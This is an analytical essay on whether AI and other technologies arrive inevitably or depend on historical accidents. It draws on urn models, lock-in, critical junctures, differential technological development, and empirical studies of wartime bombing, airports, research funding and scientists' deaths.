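Drago is right, as a simple count shows. Two independent lines of technology, each with five steps in a fixed order, can be combined into one sequence in 252 ways. Real technologies also depend on one another less strictly than the word "prerequisite" suggests. The chart that Asterisk describes has over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections, but some of the connections are borrowings that an inventor could have done without. The astronomer Pierre Janssen based an 1874 camera for photographing Venus on the Colt revolver, and his camera led,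 through another inventor's "photographic gun", to Thomas Edison's movie camera of 1891, but cinema could probably have been invented without handguns.

Barnett and colleagues next cite examples of simultaneous invention (Hall and Héroult, the jet engine and the telephone), along with Merton's claim about singletons. They conclude that once the prerequisites exist, "invention follows quickly". That is often true, but there are large exceptions. Craftsmen could blow glass about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, according to Asterisk. Drago adds that in the second century BC the Greeks built a geared machine that calculated the positions of the heavenly bodies, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. These cases show that an invention can come more than a thousand years after its prerequisites,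 though not that it can fail to arrive for ever.

The essay's AI example is GPT-4. Using Nvidia's revenue, the essay estimates that enough computing power to train a model of its level became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That two-year gap is short compared with the hourglass's. Modern research has far more people looking for the next step, which is the condition Merton emphasised.

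Still, earlier decisions to pursue AI helped determine when the necessary computing power became available. Nvidia made more chips because customers ordered more, and some of those customers wanted them for AI. To judge how replaceable OpenAI was, we need to know when a second team would have succeeded without learning from the first. The two-year gap measures only how long the first team took.

Drago gives examples of such decisions, including Google's publication of the transformer and the donations that started OpenAI as a nonprofit. He says that choices like these brought general AI decades closer, and points out that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. His claim is too strong, since experts may have changed their forecasts because they had underestimated the technology all along. But it is a fair objection to the idea that GPT-4 would have arrived on the same date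 whatever anyone chose.

**Isolated societies.** When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They also mention the wheel as something that separate civilisations developed, which was a poor example. Drago points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a raised, paved road more than sixty miles long but had no carts. This is usually explained by a lack of suitable animals to pull them. Drago replies that they could have pushed barrows, which seems right, although barrows would have been less useful than ox carts.

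The Aztecs had the wheel but didn't build carts, which is evidence against the idea that inventions come in a fixed order or that every society finds the one efficient solution. It is weaker evidence against the idea that societies eventually make the same inventions, because the Spanish brought carts with them and we can't know whether the Aztecs would have built their own by 1900. The comparison also covers too long a period to tell us much about AI. After ten thousand years of separate development, two societies can be alike in many ways and still be many centuries apart in the technologies that decide a war. In 1519 the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of them.

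**Failed bans.** Barnett and colleagues then list attempts to control technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. (That last example is weaker, because it judges a control on printing by what happened to a religion.)

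The paper addresses two apparent counterexamples. It argues that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job, and that human cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades to give anyone an advantage. It concludes that bans fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

Drago notes that this claim is much narrower than the claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist. He also calls the position unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, defenders of the position can say afterwards that its advantage was not decisive, and if a society never develops it, they can say that we have not waited long enough. This is probably his best objection, and it applies to the claim about arrival as well as the claim about order. The narrower claim could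 be tested only if its supporters named the decisive technologies in advance and gave a date for each.

How long a ban lasts before it fails also matters. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for several centuries, although foreigners would have paid a great deal for the technique. If a ban on some kind of AI lasted even a tenth as long, the companies, governments and laws in place when the technology finally arrived might be very different from today's.

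Drago's example of successful steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it while it was too expensive to compete, and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. This is good evidence that people can change the order in which technologies mature, but not that they can prevent one from arriving, since solar panels might have become cheap anyway, only more slowly.

The last step applies the argument to the full automation of work. A person has to be present to clean a room with a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to have the same advantage in virtually every job, so they expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them in the long run.

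Drago answers that people whose jobs are at risk will pay for AI that keeps them competitive. He expects the makers of these tools to have more customers than the makers of full automation, and so to learn and improve faster. But he worries that this market will shrink once many people have lost their incomes. His case therefore depends on which kind of AI comes first, so it relies on the claim about order. That order would affect what eventually arrives only if the early lead lasted.

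Drago also argues that people who really thought their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it. This criticism is unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who say full automation is certain but its date is not. They want it sooner because they expect it to produce medical cures and great wealth. So on their view, an event that changed only the timing of AI could affect billions of lives.

### Eventual arrival and its condition

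The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more careful version of the claim about arrival, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture covers capabilities such as flight, not particular aircraft. It does not specify when or in what order these capabilities will arrive, or who will own the technology.

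The condition that development continues is stricter than it may look. With five teams at work, the chance that nobody has succeeded after *t* years is *e*^(−0.5*t*), which is below 1 per cent after ten years and keeps falling towards zero, so success seems certain in the end. If interest fades, however, and the combined rate halves each year, from 50 per cent in the first year to 25 per cent in the second and so on, the rates never add up to more than 1. There is then a chance of *e*^(−1), or about 37 per cent, that the invention never comes. This can happen without a ban on the research if people lose interest quickly and do not regain it.

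A catastrophe could also end development. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. We don't know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. If nuclear war had followed, many technologies might have come centuries late or not at all. Such moments are rare, but they are a better objection than unused wheels to the idea that inventions eventually arrive, because that depends on development continuing.

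It is less clear that ordinary accidents add up to a different future. A technology might require a hundred steps in a row, each taking a year on average, with a standard deviation of one year. If the delays are independent, the whole sequence takes about a hundred years, give or take ten. Relative to its length, the total is much more predictable than any single step because long and short delays partly cancel. They don't cancel if a few delays are far longer than the rest, as with the Greek calculating machine. One accident can then matter more than the other ninety-nine steps together, though in this example it still changes only the date and not the sequence of steps.

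Fisher and Severini report that in 2009 Bostrom also said the arrival of a "posthuman" condition depended on whether current trends in technology continue and whether machines far more intelligent than people are possible. He thought both likely but did not claim that either was guaranteed.

### Why some technologies are hard to refuse

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, to explain why people would have to adopt a technology once it became possible. Some technologies and institutions make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that adopt them tend to grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Those that refuse lose ground until they change their minds or someone replaces their government. The technology eventually spreads almost everywhere, even though people made a decision each time it was adopted.

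Dafoe argued that technological determinists and their critics can both be right because they look at different scales. Someone who studies one factory or ministry will find arguments, alternatives and choices, while someone who studies many countries over centuries may find that competition removed most of those that chose differently.

Competition can make an invention nearly impossible to refuse once it exists, even if its date depended on a single person. If only one person had ever invented gunpowder weapons, other armies would still have had strong reasons to copy them. For AI, we therefore need to know both how many teams might make the same invention and how severely a country or company would suffer if it declined to use what another had built.

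The pressure to improve a technology varies with the competition. After Japan's civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, its rulers had few rivals at home and little to fear from abroad, and they did little to improve their guns for some two hundred years. This left Japan vulnerable when American warships arrived in 1853. An event that starts or ends a rivalry can therefore matter more than one that removes an inventor.

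Coordination can also weaken the pressure. Barnett and colleagues argue from past failures to control technology, but people's ability to make agreements and check that others keep them can change. If it improved enough, people might be able to refuse a technology that nobody could safely have refused a century earlier. This objection applies to whether a technology arrives at all, as well as to the order in which technologies arrive, because rivals who can trust each other to hold back need not build it. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons in support of their argument, but that history is mixed. None of the five original nuclear powers has disarmed. However, the number of warheads is well below its Cold War peak, no state has used one in war since 1945, and most countries that could build them have not.

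### How views of history affect forecasts

Much of this dispute is about how to read the past, and Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future are too. They distinguish *transformationalists*, who expect AI to match human abilities and transform society, from *sceptics*, who doubt it. Each position has a strong and a weak version, depending on how confident its holders are. They identify three questions that divide the sides and that technical knowledge of AI does not settle: whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast technology, and whether progress will be exponential, steady or slower than before.

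The answer can depend almost entirely on the period chosen. Human history as a whole shows long stagnation followed by rapid growth, and someone looking at all of it may take GPT-4 as the next point on a steepening curve. In recent decades, the more noticeable trend may be that research has become less productive. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so it takes ever more effort to produce new ideas at the same rate.

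Both supporters and critics of exponential forecasts can rely too heavily on a curve. Theodore Modis, a critic, prefers S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would settle at around 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent. Modis had warned that his forecast was only notional, but it shows that forecasters who expect limits can put them in the wrong place.

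Surveying experts does not remove the problem. In 2014 Bostrom used expert surveys to argue that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of this century. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 per cent of those approached replied, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. People who attend a conference on the future of AI are more likely than others to expect AI to have a dramatic future, so their answers may repeat an existing view of history rather than test it.

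Fisher and Severini perhaps make the disagreement sound harder to resolve than it is. Measurement can partly settle whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, and competing curves give different predictions for the next few years. But measuring speed would not show whether the order of developments was fixed, or whether another company would have made the same system.

Fisher and Severini argue that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. A company or government that is sure somebody will build AGI has a strong reason to try to be first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. By contrast, neither Hall nor Héroult was racing a rival he had heard of. If AI companies are working on AGI mainly because they expect their rivals to, they are not independent like the five teams in the example,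 where the other four carry on at the same rate when one drops out. If one company withdrew and the others believed it, they could slow down too.

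## How can a brief event have a permanent effect?

An event is over in days or months, so if its effect is permanent, something else must keep the effect going. One way to see what that might be is to start with a steady trend plus a disturbance:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *u*(*t*), where *u*(*t*) = *r* × *u*(*t* − 1) + shock.

Here *y*(*t*) is some measure of AI in year *t*, *a* is its starting level, *b* is the amount it normally rises each year, and *u*(*t*) is its distance from the trend. The shock is whatever this year's events add to or take away from that distance, and *r* is the fraction of last year's distance that remains. If *r* is 0.5, half of a shock remains after one year, a quarter after two, and about 3 per cent after five. If *r* is 1, the shock never fades. The effect of a change in *b*, by contrast, grows for as long as the new rate lasts.

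Suppose the best score on a test of AI capability rises by 15 points a year. If development stops for six months and then resumes at the old pace, every later score is 7.5 points lower than it would have been, but AI stays only six months behind. If progress instead slows permanently to 12 points a year, the score is 15 points lower after five years, which puts AI a year behind, and the gap keeps growing.

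| Years later | Points lost if developers catch up (*r* = 0.5) | Points lost if they never catch up (*r* = 1) | Points lost if progress slows to 12 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | under 0.01 | 7.5 | 30 |

Developers might well catch up. If chips kept getting cheaper and researchers kept thinking during the halt, the postponed experiments could go faster afterwards, which would make *r* less than 1.

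Points can also mislead when the trend is not a straight line. If progress later doubled to 30 points a year, a six-month delay would leave AI 15 points behind instead of 7.5, even though the delay was no longer. It's therefore safer to measure the delay in time than in points.

Like Ord's curve of humanity's future, the trend model follows only one quantity, so it cannot represent a change of direction. We need a model with at least two possible outcomes for that.

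### Red and black balls

The standard example is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The balls can represent users of two rival technologies, with each newcomer copying a randomly chosen user. This is a simple case of *increasing returns*, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

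Before the first draw, the expected final share of red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the expected final share of red rises to 2/3. The next draw does not change this expectation on average. There is a 2/3 chance that red's share will rise to 3/4 and a 1/3 chance that it will fall to 1/2, and

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

The same holds at every later draw, so the best forecast of the final share is always the present share.

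If the urn had started with 50 balls of each colour, one red draw would have moved red's expected share only to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. Red's chance of ending up with the majority would have been 54 per cent, compared with 75 per cent after a first red draw from the small urn. The same event therefore matters much more when few people have chosen. A late event can have as much effect if it is large enough. Adding 50 red balls at once to the urn of 50 and 50 also brings red's share to 2/3.

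Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, shows that the urn can settle at any share of red, such as 63 or 80 per cent, and that the order of the draws does not matter. Three reds followed by a black leave the same urn as a black followed by three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1/20. The first draw is important because it makes more draws of the same colour likely. But once we know how many reds and blacks have been drawn, knowing which colour came first does not help us predict later draws. Page therefore doesn't count the Pólya urn as a case of *path dependence*, in which a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions.

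If we add a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, an early lead disappears, because each red draw makes black more likely next time. The urn returns to half and half. Public reactions to AI might work like this, for instance if an alarming release led to stricter laws. The gradual scenarios that Jedlička criticises leave out this kind of feedback.

Page also draws on a theorem about when history cannot matter in the long run. It applies to a system that has a finite number of possible states, has fixed chances of moving between them, and can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. The long-run pattern of such a system is the same whatever happened first. Anyone who claims that an event had a permanent effect on such a system must say which condition failed. The event may have changed the chances of moving between states, for example, or made it impossible to return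 to an earlier state.

Even when the conditions hold, history can affect what happens along the way. Page's example is the westward expansion of the United States. The discovery of gold near Sutter's Mill in California affected which regions filled up first, but Americans would probably have eventually moved from Ohio to California without it.

### How a lead becomes permanent

In the Pólya urn the losing colour survives, usually with a substantial share. *Lock-in* is a more extreme state, in which switching to a rival option has become too costly to happen unaided. It requires stronger returns. If each colour's chance of being added is proportional to the square of its number of balls, two reds and one black give red a chance of 4/5 instead of 2/3. Under this rule, after a first red draw, there is a 54 per cent chance that nobody will ever add another black ball, whereas in the ordinary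 urn someone always does eventually.

In urns of this more general type, the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its present share. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups had discovered them independently by 1983. One group included the economist W. Brian Arthur, who used the idea to explain how one technology comes to be adopted over another in a market. Economists already knew that increasing returns could let one firm take a whole market, but not how to predict which firm. Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", as quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

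Arthur's best-known treatment is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which uses a model from his earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The model replaces the urn with a line of people who each choose technology A or B and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

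For example, suppose that people who prefer A value it at 10 plus the number of people already using it, and value B at 5 plus the number using B. For people who prefer B, the 10 and the 5 are swapped. At first everyone chooses their favourite, so the lead moves up and down at random. But if B gets six users ahead, everyone chooses B from then on, because the six extra users outweigh even an A supporter's preference of 5.

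With these numbers, one technology or the other locks in after 36 people on average. If the first person happens to choose A, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 58 per cent. A lead of three raises it to 75 per cent.

Undoing the result soon becomes expensive. When B is six users ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next person who prefers A to choose it. When B is fifty ahead, the subsidy would have to be over 45. Arthur concluded that small taxes or subsidies cannot reverse lock-in, and that the winner need not be the better technology. People may be stuck with B even if A would have improved faster with use, because too few chose A early on. The best-known supposed example, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed.

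Arthur called the causes of such outcomes "historical small events", and defined them as events outside the observer's knowledge. In the model, these are the times when people choose. An event can therefore be small in his sense but enormous in other ways. The launch of ChatGPT would be a small event in a model that included only the cost of computing and the demand for software.

Lock-in also depends on the model's assumptions. Arthur acknowledged that if the benefits of wider use eventually level off, both technologies may survive. If the benefits fall with use, as when power companies run out of good sites for dams, the market settles at a predictable split. He also assumed that nobody owns the technologies or can cut their prices to win customers, which is untrue of most AI products. His adopters never switch, but someone can move from one chatbot to another in a minute. The model better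 fits a company that has spent years writing software for one make of chip.

Increasing returns do not guarantee that early events matter. Page describes an urn in which both colours have increasing returns, but brown's are so much stronger than maroon's that brown takes over every time. If neural networks had a similar advantage over symbolic AI, an early setback could have delayed their success but not prevented it.

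Lasting effects can also have causes other than increasing returns. Page discusses the political scientist Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance. During the Second World War, the government stopped firms from raising wages but not from offering benefits, so firms competed for workers by providing health insurance. Workers and unions came to expect it, more employers followed, and the practice continued after the wage controls ended. Page thinks it would be too simple to call this increasing returns, because the controls had ruled out higher pay and the health system that grew up around employers made it harder for people to buy their own insurance. By analogy, a temporary restriction on one kind of AI might have its most lasting effect through whatever developers built in the meantime.

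**Expectations.** People sometimes choose a technology because they expect others to choose it, and Arthur noted that such expectations can be self-fulfilling even if there was little reason for them at first. Jedlička uses Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A rumour that lasts only a day can close the bank permanently. In the same way, a company might lose its place in AI after a bad month if investors and staff decided that it was finished, however good its models were.

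*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) compares science to a walker in fog who always takes the steepest step downhill and so ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. Research can get locked in to existing methods in a similar way, because universities teach them, reviewers judge new work by them, and funders want evidence that a project is feasible, which is easier to provide for a familiar method. The walker returns to the same valley after any push too small to carry them over the ridge, so whether a shock to research fades or lasts may depend on its size.

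Mabrok claims that science is "almost certainly" not in the deepest valley. This is hard to test because we can't measure the merits of a framework nobody has developed. The comparison explains how a field could get stuck without showing that any particular field is stuck.

### When a delay changes the order

Even without lock-in, a delay can change the outcome if it affects one technology more than another. Suppose developers would otherwise build a dangerous capability in year 6 and a safeguard against it in year 7, leaving one year without protection. If an accident delays only the capability by two years, it arrives in year 8, a year after the safeguard, but if the accident delays both by two years, there is still a year without protection.

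Nick Bostrom proposes *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. This fits with his conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability, because the proposal requires only that some capabilities come before others.

A common objection is that safety work may depend on capability work. For example, nobody could use RLHF to improve a language model's answers until language models could give answers. When a safeguard depends on a capability, delaying the capability also delays the safeguard.

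How much this matters depends on the degree of dependence. Let *d* be the capability's delay in years, and let *c* be the fraction of that delay that passes to the safeguard. The capability now arrives in year 6 + *d* and the safeguard in year 7 + *cd*. The safeguard comes first only if

*d* > 1/(1 − *c*).

If the safeguard is completely independent, any delay of more than a year is enough. If half of the delay passes on to the safeguard, the total delay must be more than two years, and if nine-tenths passes on, more than ten. If all of it passes on, no delay is long enough.

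The objection is therefore strong for safeguards that researchers must test on the most advanced models, and weaker for laws, trained inspectors or secure data centres, which people can prepare beforehand. Any proposal to slow AI for safety depends on an assumption about *c*, and the right value probably varies a lot between safeguards.

The order matters in the long run only if something irreversible happens during the gap. If the year without protection passes safely and firms can then add the safeguard cheaply, AI in year 10 may be much the same whichever came first. It will be different if a catastrophe happens that year, or if firms build so much around unsafe systems that they refuse to replace them.

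### Critical junctures

An urn model's outcome comes from many random draws, but in politics a few powerful people may decide the outcome deliberately. Arthur illustrated increasing returns with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If by chance one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else follows. Capoccia and Kelemen object in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) that governments often chose which side people drove on. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe.

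Capoccia and Kelemen define a *critical juncture* as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. Normally, economic conditions and existing institutions leave decision-makers little freedom. During a critical juncture these constraints loosen, and the choices people make start a process that restricts later choices. The period has to be short compared with that process, so a decade might count if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the following year. A juncture is critical only for a particular institution. A crisis could transform a country's political parties and leave its courts untouched, and a crisis at an AI company could change who owns it without affecting how anyone trains models.

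They suggest measuring how critical a juncture was by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)/(1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁/*T*₀).

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is the length of the juncture, and *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The score is high if a short period makes a distant outcome much more likely. If a month of decisions raises the probability of an outcome from 10 to 60 per cent ten years before it happens, the score is about 1.6. If a month of decisions raises it from 90 to 95 per cent two months before it happens, the score is about 0.03. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, since the probabilities are usually guesses. They mean the formula to clarify what historians disagree about when they claim that different moments were decisive.

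By this standard, a necessary step may not be a critical one. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that European law overrode national law. The European Union's legal system could not have developed as it did without these doctrines. But Capoccia and Kelemen argue that the court had a lasting interest in extending its own power and a steady flow of cases that allowed it to do so. If the court had not adopted the doctrines then, it might well have adopted them later.

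Capoccia and Kelemen think the real critical juncture was the negotiation of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958. The treaty allowed national courts to refer questions to the European court, and these referrals supplied the cases on which it ruled. A low-ranking German customs official had suggested the provision, and the governments did not foresee its consequences. So the rulings may have affected only the timing of European legal integration, while the provision affected its direction. The claim about direction is less certain, because Capoccia and Kelemen do not examine in detail whether governments would later have added a similar procedure for other reasons.

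A sudden change can happen without a critical juncture, because slow causes can build up until they pass a tipping point. If computing gets steadily cheaper, a new kind of AI may suddenly become affordable even though no decision made at that time mattered more than usual. So the rapid spread of ChatGPT doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's decision to launch it was critical.

A period can be a critical juncture even if no change follows. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that using the term only after something has changed leaves out the near misses, when change was possible but the old order recovered. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. That week may still have been a critical juncture for control of the company. If we study only the crises that led to change, we can't tell how they differed from the others, and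 we will probably exaggerate how often crises have this effect.

Capoccia and Kelemen recommend using records from the time to find out which options people had, seriously considered and narrowly rejected. They praise a study by the historian Henry Ashby Turner of the thirty days before Hitler became German chancellor in January 1933. Turner concluded that about a dozen men made the important decisions and were free to make different ones. His counterfactual is convincing partly because it is so limited. He thought that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but that a military regime was.

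### How to tell the models apart

A single comparison is not enough to distinguish a halt from a slowdown. In the capability example, a six-month halt leaves capability 7.5 points below where it would have been, and so does a slowdown from 15 to 12 points a year after two and a half years. Only later measurements can show whether the gap keeps widening, as it would under a slowdown.

A permanent shock is harder to distinguish from one that fades slowly. If *r* is 0.9, a loss of 7.5 points shrinks to 4.4 after five years, and ordinary variation in the scores might hide the difference between 7.5 and 4.4. In both cases, we need an estimate of what the score would have been without the event. A forecast published before the event is better than one made afterwards, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result.

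**Increasing returns.** The useful evidence here is what newcomers choose. If 60 per cent of existing users have a technology, the share of newcomers who choose it should be 60 per cent in the ordinary Pólya urn, 69 per cent if choices depend on the square of the number of users, and 40 per cent in the urn that returns to half and half. But a better product would also attract more newcomers, so a high share doesn't prove that past adoption was the cause.

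Comparing separate markets is a better test of whether an early lead mattered. The British drive on the left and the French on the right, although neither side is better, which is good evidence that the early choice mattered. If the same technology wins in every market, even where a rival led at first, early leads probably made little difference. There may be few such comparisons for AI, because the leading companies sell to much of the world and copy one another.

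We can also test for lock-in by watching what happens after the original cause is gone. If a government ends a subsidy or a ban and people return to the old technology, they were not locked in. If they stay with the new one, we still have to find out whether switching back would cost too much or they simply prefer it.

To judge whether a delay put a safeguard ahead of a capability, we need to know what safety researchers did during the delay. *c* was low if they made progress with the models they already had, and high if they spent the time waiting for access to a more advanced model.

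**Critical junctures.** The test for a critical juncture is whether the same choice would have had much less effect a year earlier or later. Letters, minutes and draft agreements may show that decision-makers had a real alternative for a few weeks and then lost it. If they could have made the same decision at any time over five years with the same result, the month they made it was not a critical juncture.

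## What did shocks to other technologies and sciences change?

Estimating what would have happened without a shock is easier when the shock hits some places or fields and misses similar ones. AI offers few such comparisons, but economists have made them for cities, airports, wartime inventions and medical research. The comparisons for typewriter keyboards and nuclear reactors are much rougher, and people still argue about them.

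### Cities that recovered and an airport that moved

In the last months of the Second World War, American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), used the raids to test whether a temporary shock can permanently change a city's size relative to other cities. They followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. About four-fifths escaped almost untouched, often for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Sapporo was too far north for most of the bombers, and the Americans spared Niigata because they were keeping it as a possible target for an atomic bomb. They bombed Nagasaki only because cloud hid their first choice, Kokura. The choice of Nagasaki was chance in Cournot's sense, because the weather and the war plan had separate causes.

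Davis and Weinstein used essentially the model from the previous section, in which *r* is the fraction of a shock that remains, and applied it to each city's share of the national population. If *r* was 1, a city's wartime losses would not predict its later growth. If *r* was less than 1, the cities that had lost most should have grown fastest, and they did. On the simplest estimate, *r* was about zero by 1960, so the typical bombed city had completely regained its relative size within 15 years. When they allowed for each city's growth before the war, about a quarter of the loss remained in 1960 and none in 1965.

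The recovery may have been slightly less complete than that. If a quarter of a shock remains after the thirteen years from 1947 to 1960, *r* is about 0.9 a year, and 14 per cent should remain in 1965. The standard error of the 1965 estimate is 16 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 14 per cent from zero.

Government money explains little of the recovery. The four cities with the heaviest destruction grew by 55 to 96 per cent, and government money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Returning refugees may explain more, since most of the missing people were refugees. But the atomic bomb killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's residents, and the city still returned to its earlier trend, only a little later than other cities. Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery to the lasting advantages of certain places, such as rivers, coasts and plains. Most of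 the Japanese regions with the densest population in 725 were still among the densest in 1998.

The bombing changed the relative size of cities only temporarily. Geography, roads, property rights and some buildings survived it, and all of them gave people reasons to rebuild on the same spot. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007) makes this point and lists later studies of bombing. Individual Japanese industries returned to their old locations, and the American bombing of Vietnam seems to have had no permanent effect on where people lived, but some researchers found lasting changes among West German cities. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* likewise calls the findings on bombing mixed. Population is also a coarse measure, because a city may regain its old share with different people, buildings and employers.

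Redding and colleagues studied a shift in German air traffic from Berlin to Frankfurt that did not reverse. In 1937 Berlin handled 30.8 per cent of Germany's air passengers and Frankfurt 9.5 per cent. After the war, the division of Germany left West Berlin surrounded by East German territory, and by 1988 it had 8.4 per cent of West Germany's passengers, while Frankfurt had 36.5 per cent. Reunification in 1990 removed the original cause of the shift, which makes this an unusually good test of lock-in. Berlin's share fell slightly over the next twelve years. Of sixteen European countries, only Germany had a different busiest airport in 2002 than in 1937.

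Frankfurt might just have become the better location. However, about 5.1 million departing passengers in 2002 came from within 50 kilometres of Berlin's airports, compared with 4.6 million for Frankfurt. Nearly half of all Frankfurt's departing passengers were changing planes, and they were there because it was already the hub. An airline or airport operator would gain from moving the hub only if

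annual gain ÷ interest rate > cost of moving.

If a move attracted 2.5 million extra passengers a year, each worth €10 in profit, the gain would be worth roughly €0.85 billion at an interest rate of 3 per cent. Berlin's planned terminal was expected to cost about €2 billion and was at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt.

The same comparison helps explain why the Japanese cities recovered. People who had lost their homes needed new ones wherever they went, and no other city had spare houses and factories. By contrast, Germany already had a complete hub in Frankfurt in 1990. Destroying something gives its rivals a chance, but the change is more likely to last if a rival is complete before the original can recover.

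Before the war, Cologne, Hamburg and Munich had shares similar to Frankfurt's. Redding and colleagues think Frankfurt most likely became the hub because the American military chose it as its European air terminal in 1948. Frankfurt then became the main airport for the Berlin airlift and gained a second runway. So division explains why the hub left Berlin, and a single decision in 1948 probably explains where it went. Neither affected whether Germany would have a hub. Division lasted over forty years, and in polls in the 1980s fewer than one West German in ten expected to live to see it end. A closure everyone knew was temporary would have been a much weaker reason to build elsewhere.

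### Research after a war and after a death

The United States government funded very little research outside agriculture until 1940. During the war, its new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. This research contributed to radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. OSRD closed soon after the war, so we can ask what a few years of funding changed.

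Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, grouped American patents into clusters by county and technology, so that electronics and chemistry in the same county were separate clusters. They compared clusters in which the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had funded many of the patents with clusters in which it had funded none. Patenting in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

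The most extreme case was Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research. Its electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell briefly, but by 1960 they were ten times their pre-war level. In the first years of peace, the effect might have seemed to be fading.

Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for the lasting growth, and the best one remaining is a form of increasing returns, in which companies moved in, new firms started up and inventors learned from their neighbours. Neither later patents that built directly on OSRD inventions nor patents by the firms and inventors who had worked for OSRD accounted for the growth. Government research money continued to flow to some of the same places and helped them, but the growth did not depend on it.

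The effect extended to the whole country. In the technologies that OSRD had funded most, patenting grew over 50 per cent more in the United States after the war than in Britain and France. This comparison accounts for each country's general recovery by including technologies that OSRD did not fund. It is less convincing than the comparison between counties, because the American armed forces kept buying a great deal of electronics during the Cold War, which could explain part of the difference between countries.

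OSRD therefore shifted American invention towards electronics and communications, and changed where in the country it happened. But British and French inventors were patenting in the same fields, so for an outcome as broad as the existence of electronic communication, the war probably changed mainly the timing.

Mabrok argues that the project to build the atomic bomb permanently altered physics, because nuclear and particle physics received enormous funding afterwards while subjects such as fluid dynamics received comparatively little. This is plausible, but he has no comparison case in which physics developed without the war. Nuclear physics was already an exciting field in the 1930s and might have drawn money and talent anyway.

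A scientist's death is a different kind of shock because it removes one person but leaves the field's journals, equipment and funding in place. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because it persuades them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea on medical and biological research. They identified 452 leading scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. Using a computer program that sorts articles by content, they found 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had been working and matched them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

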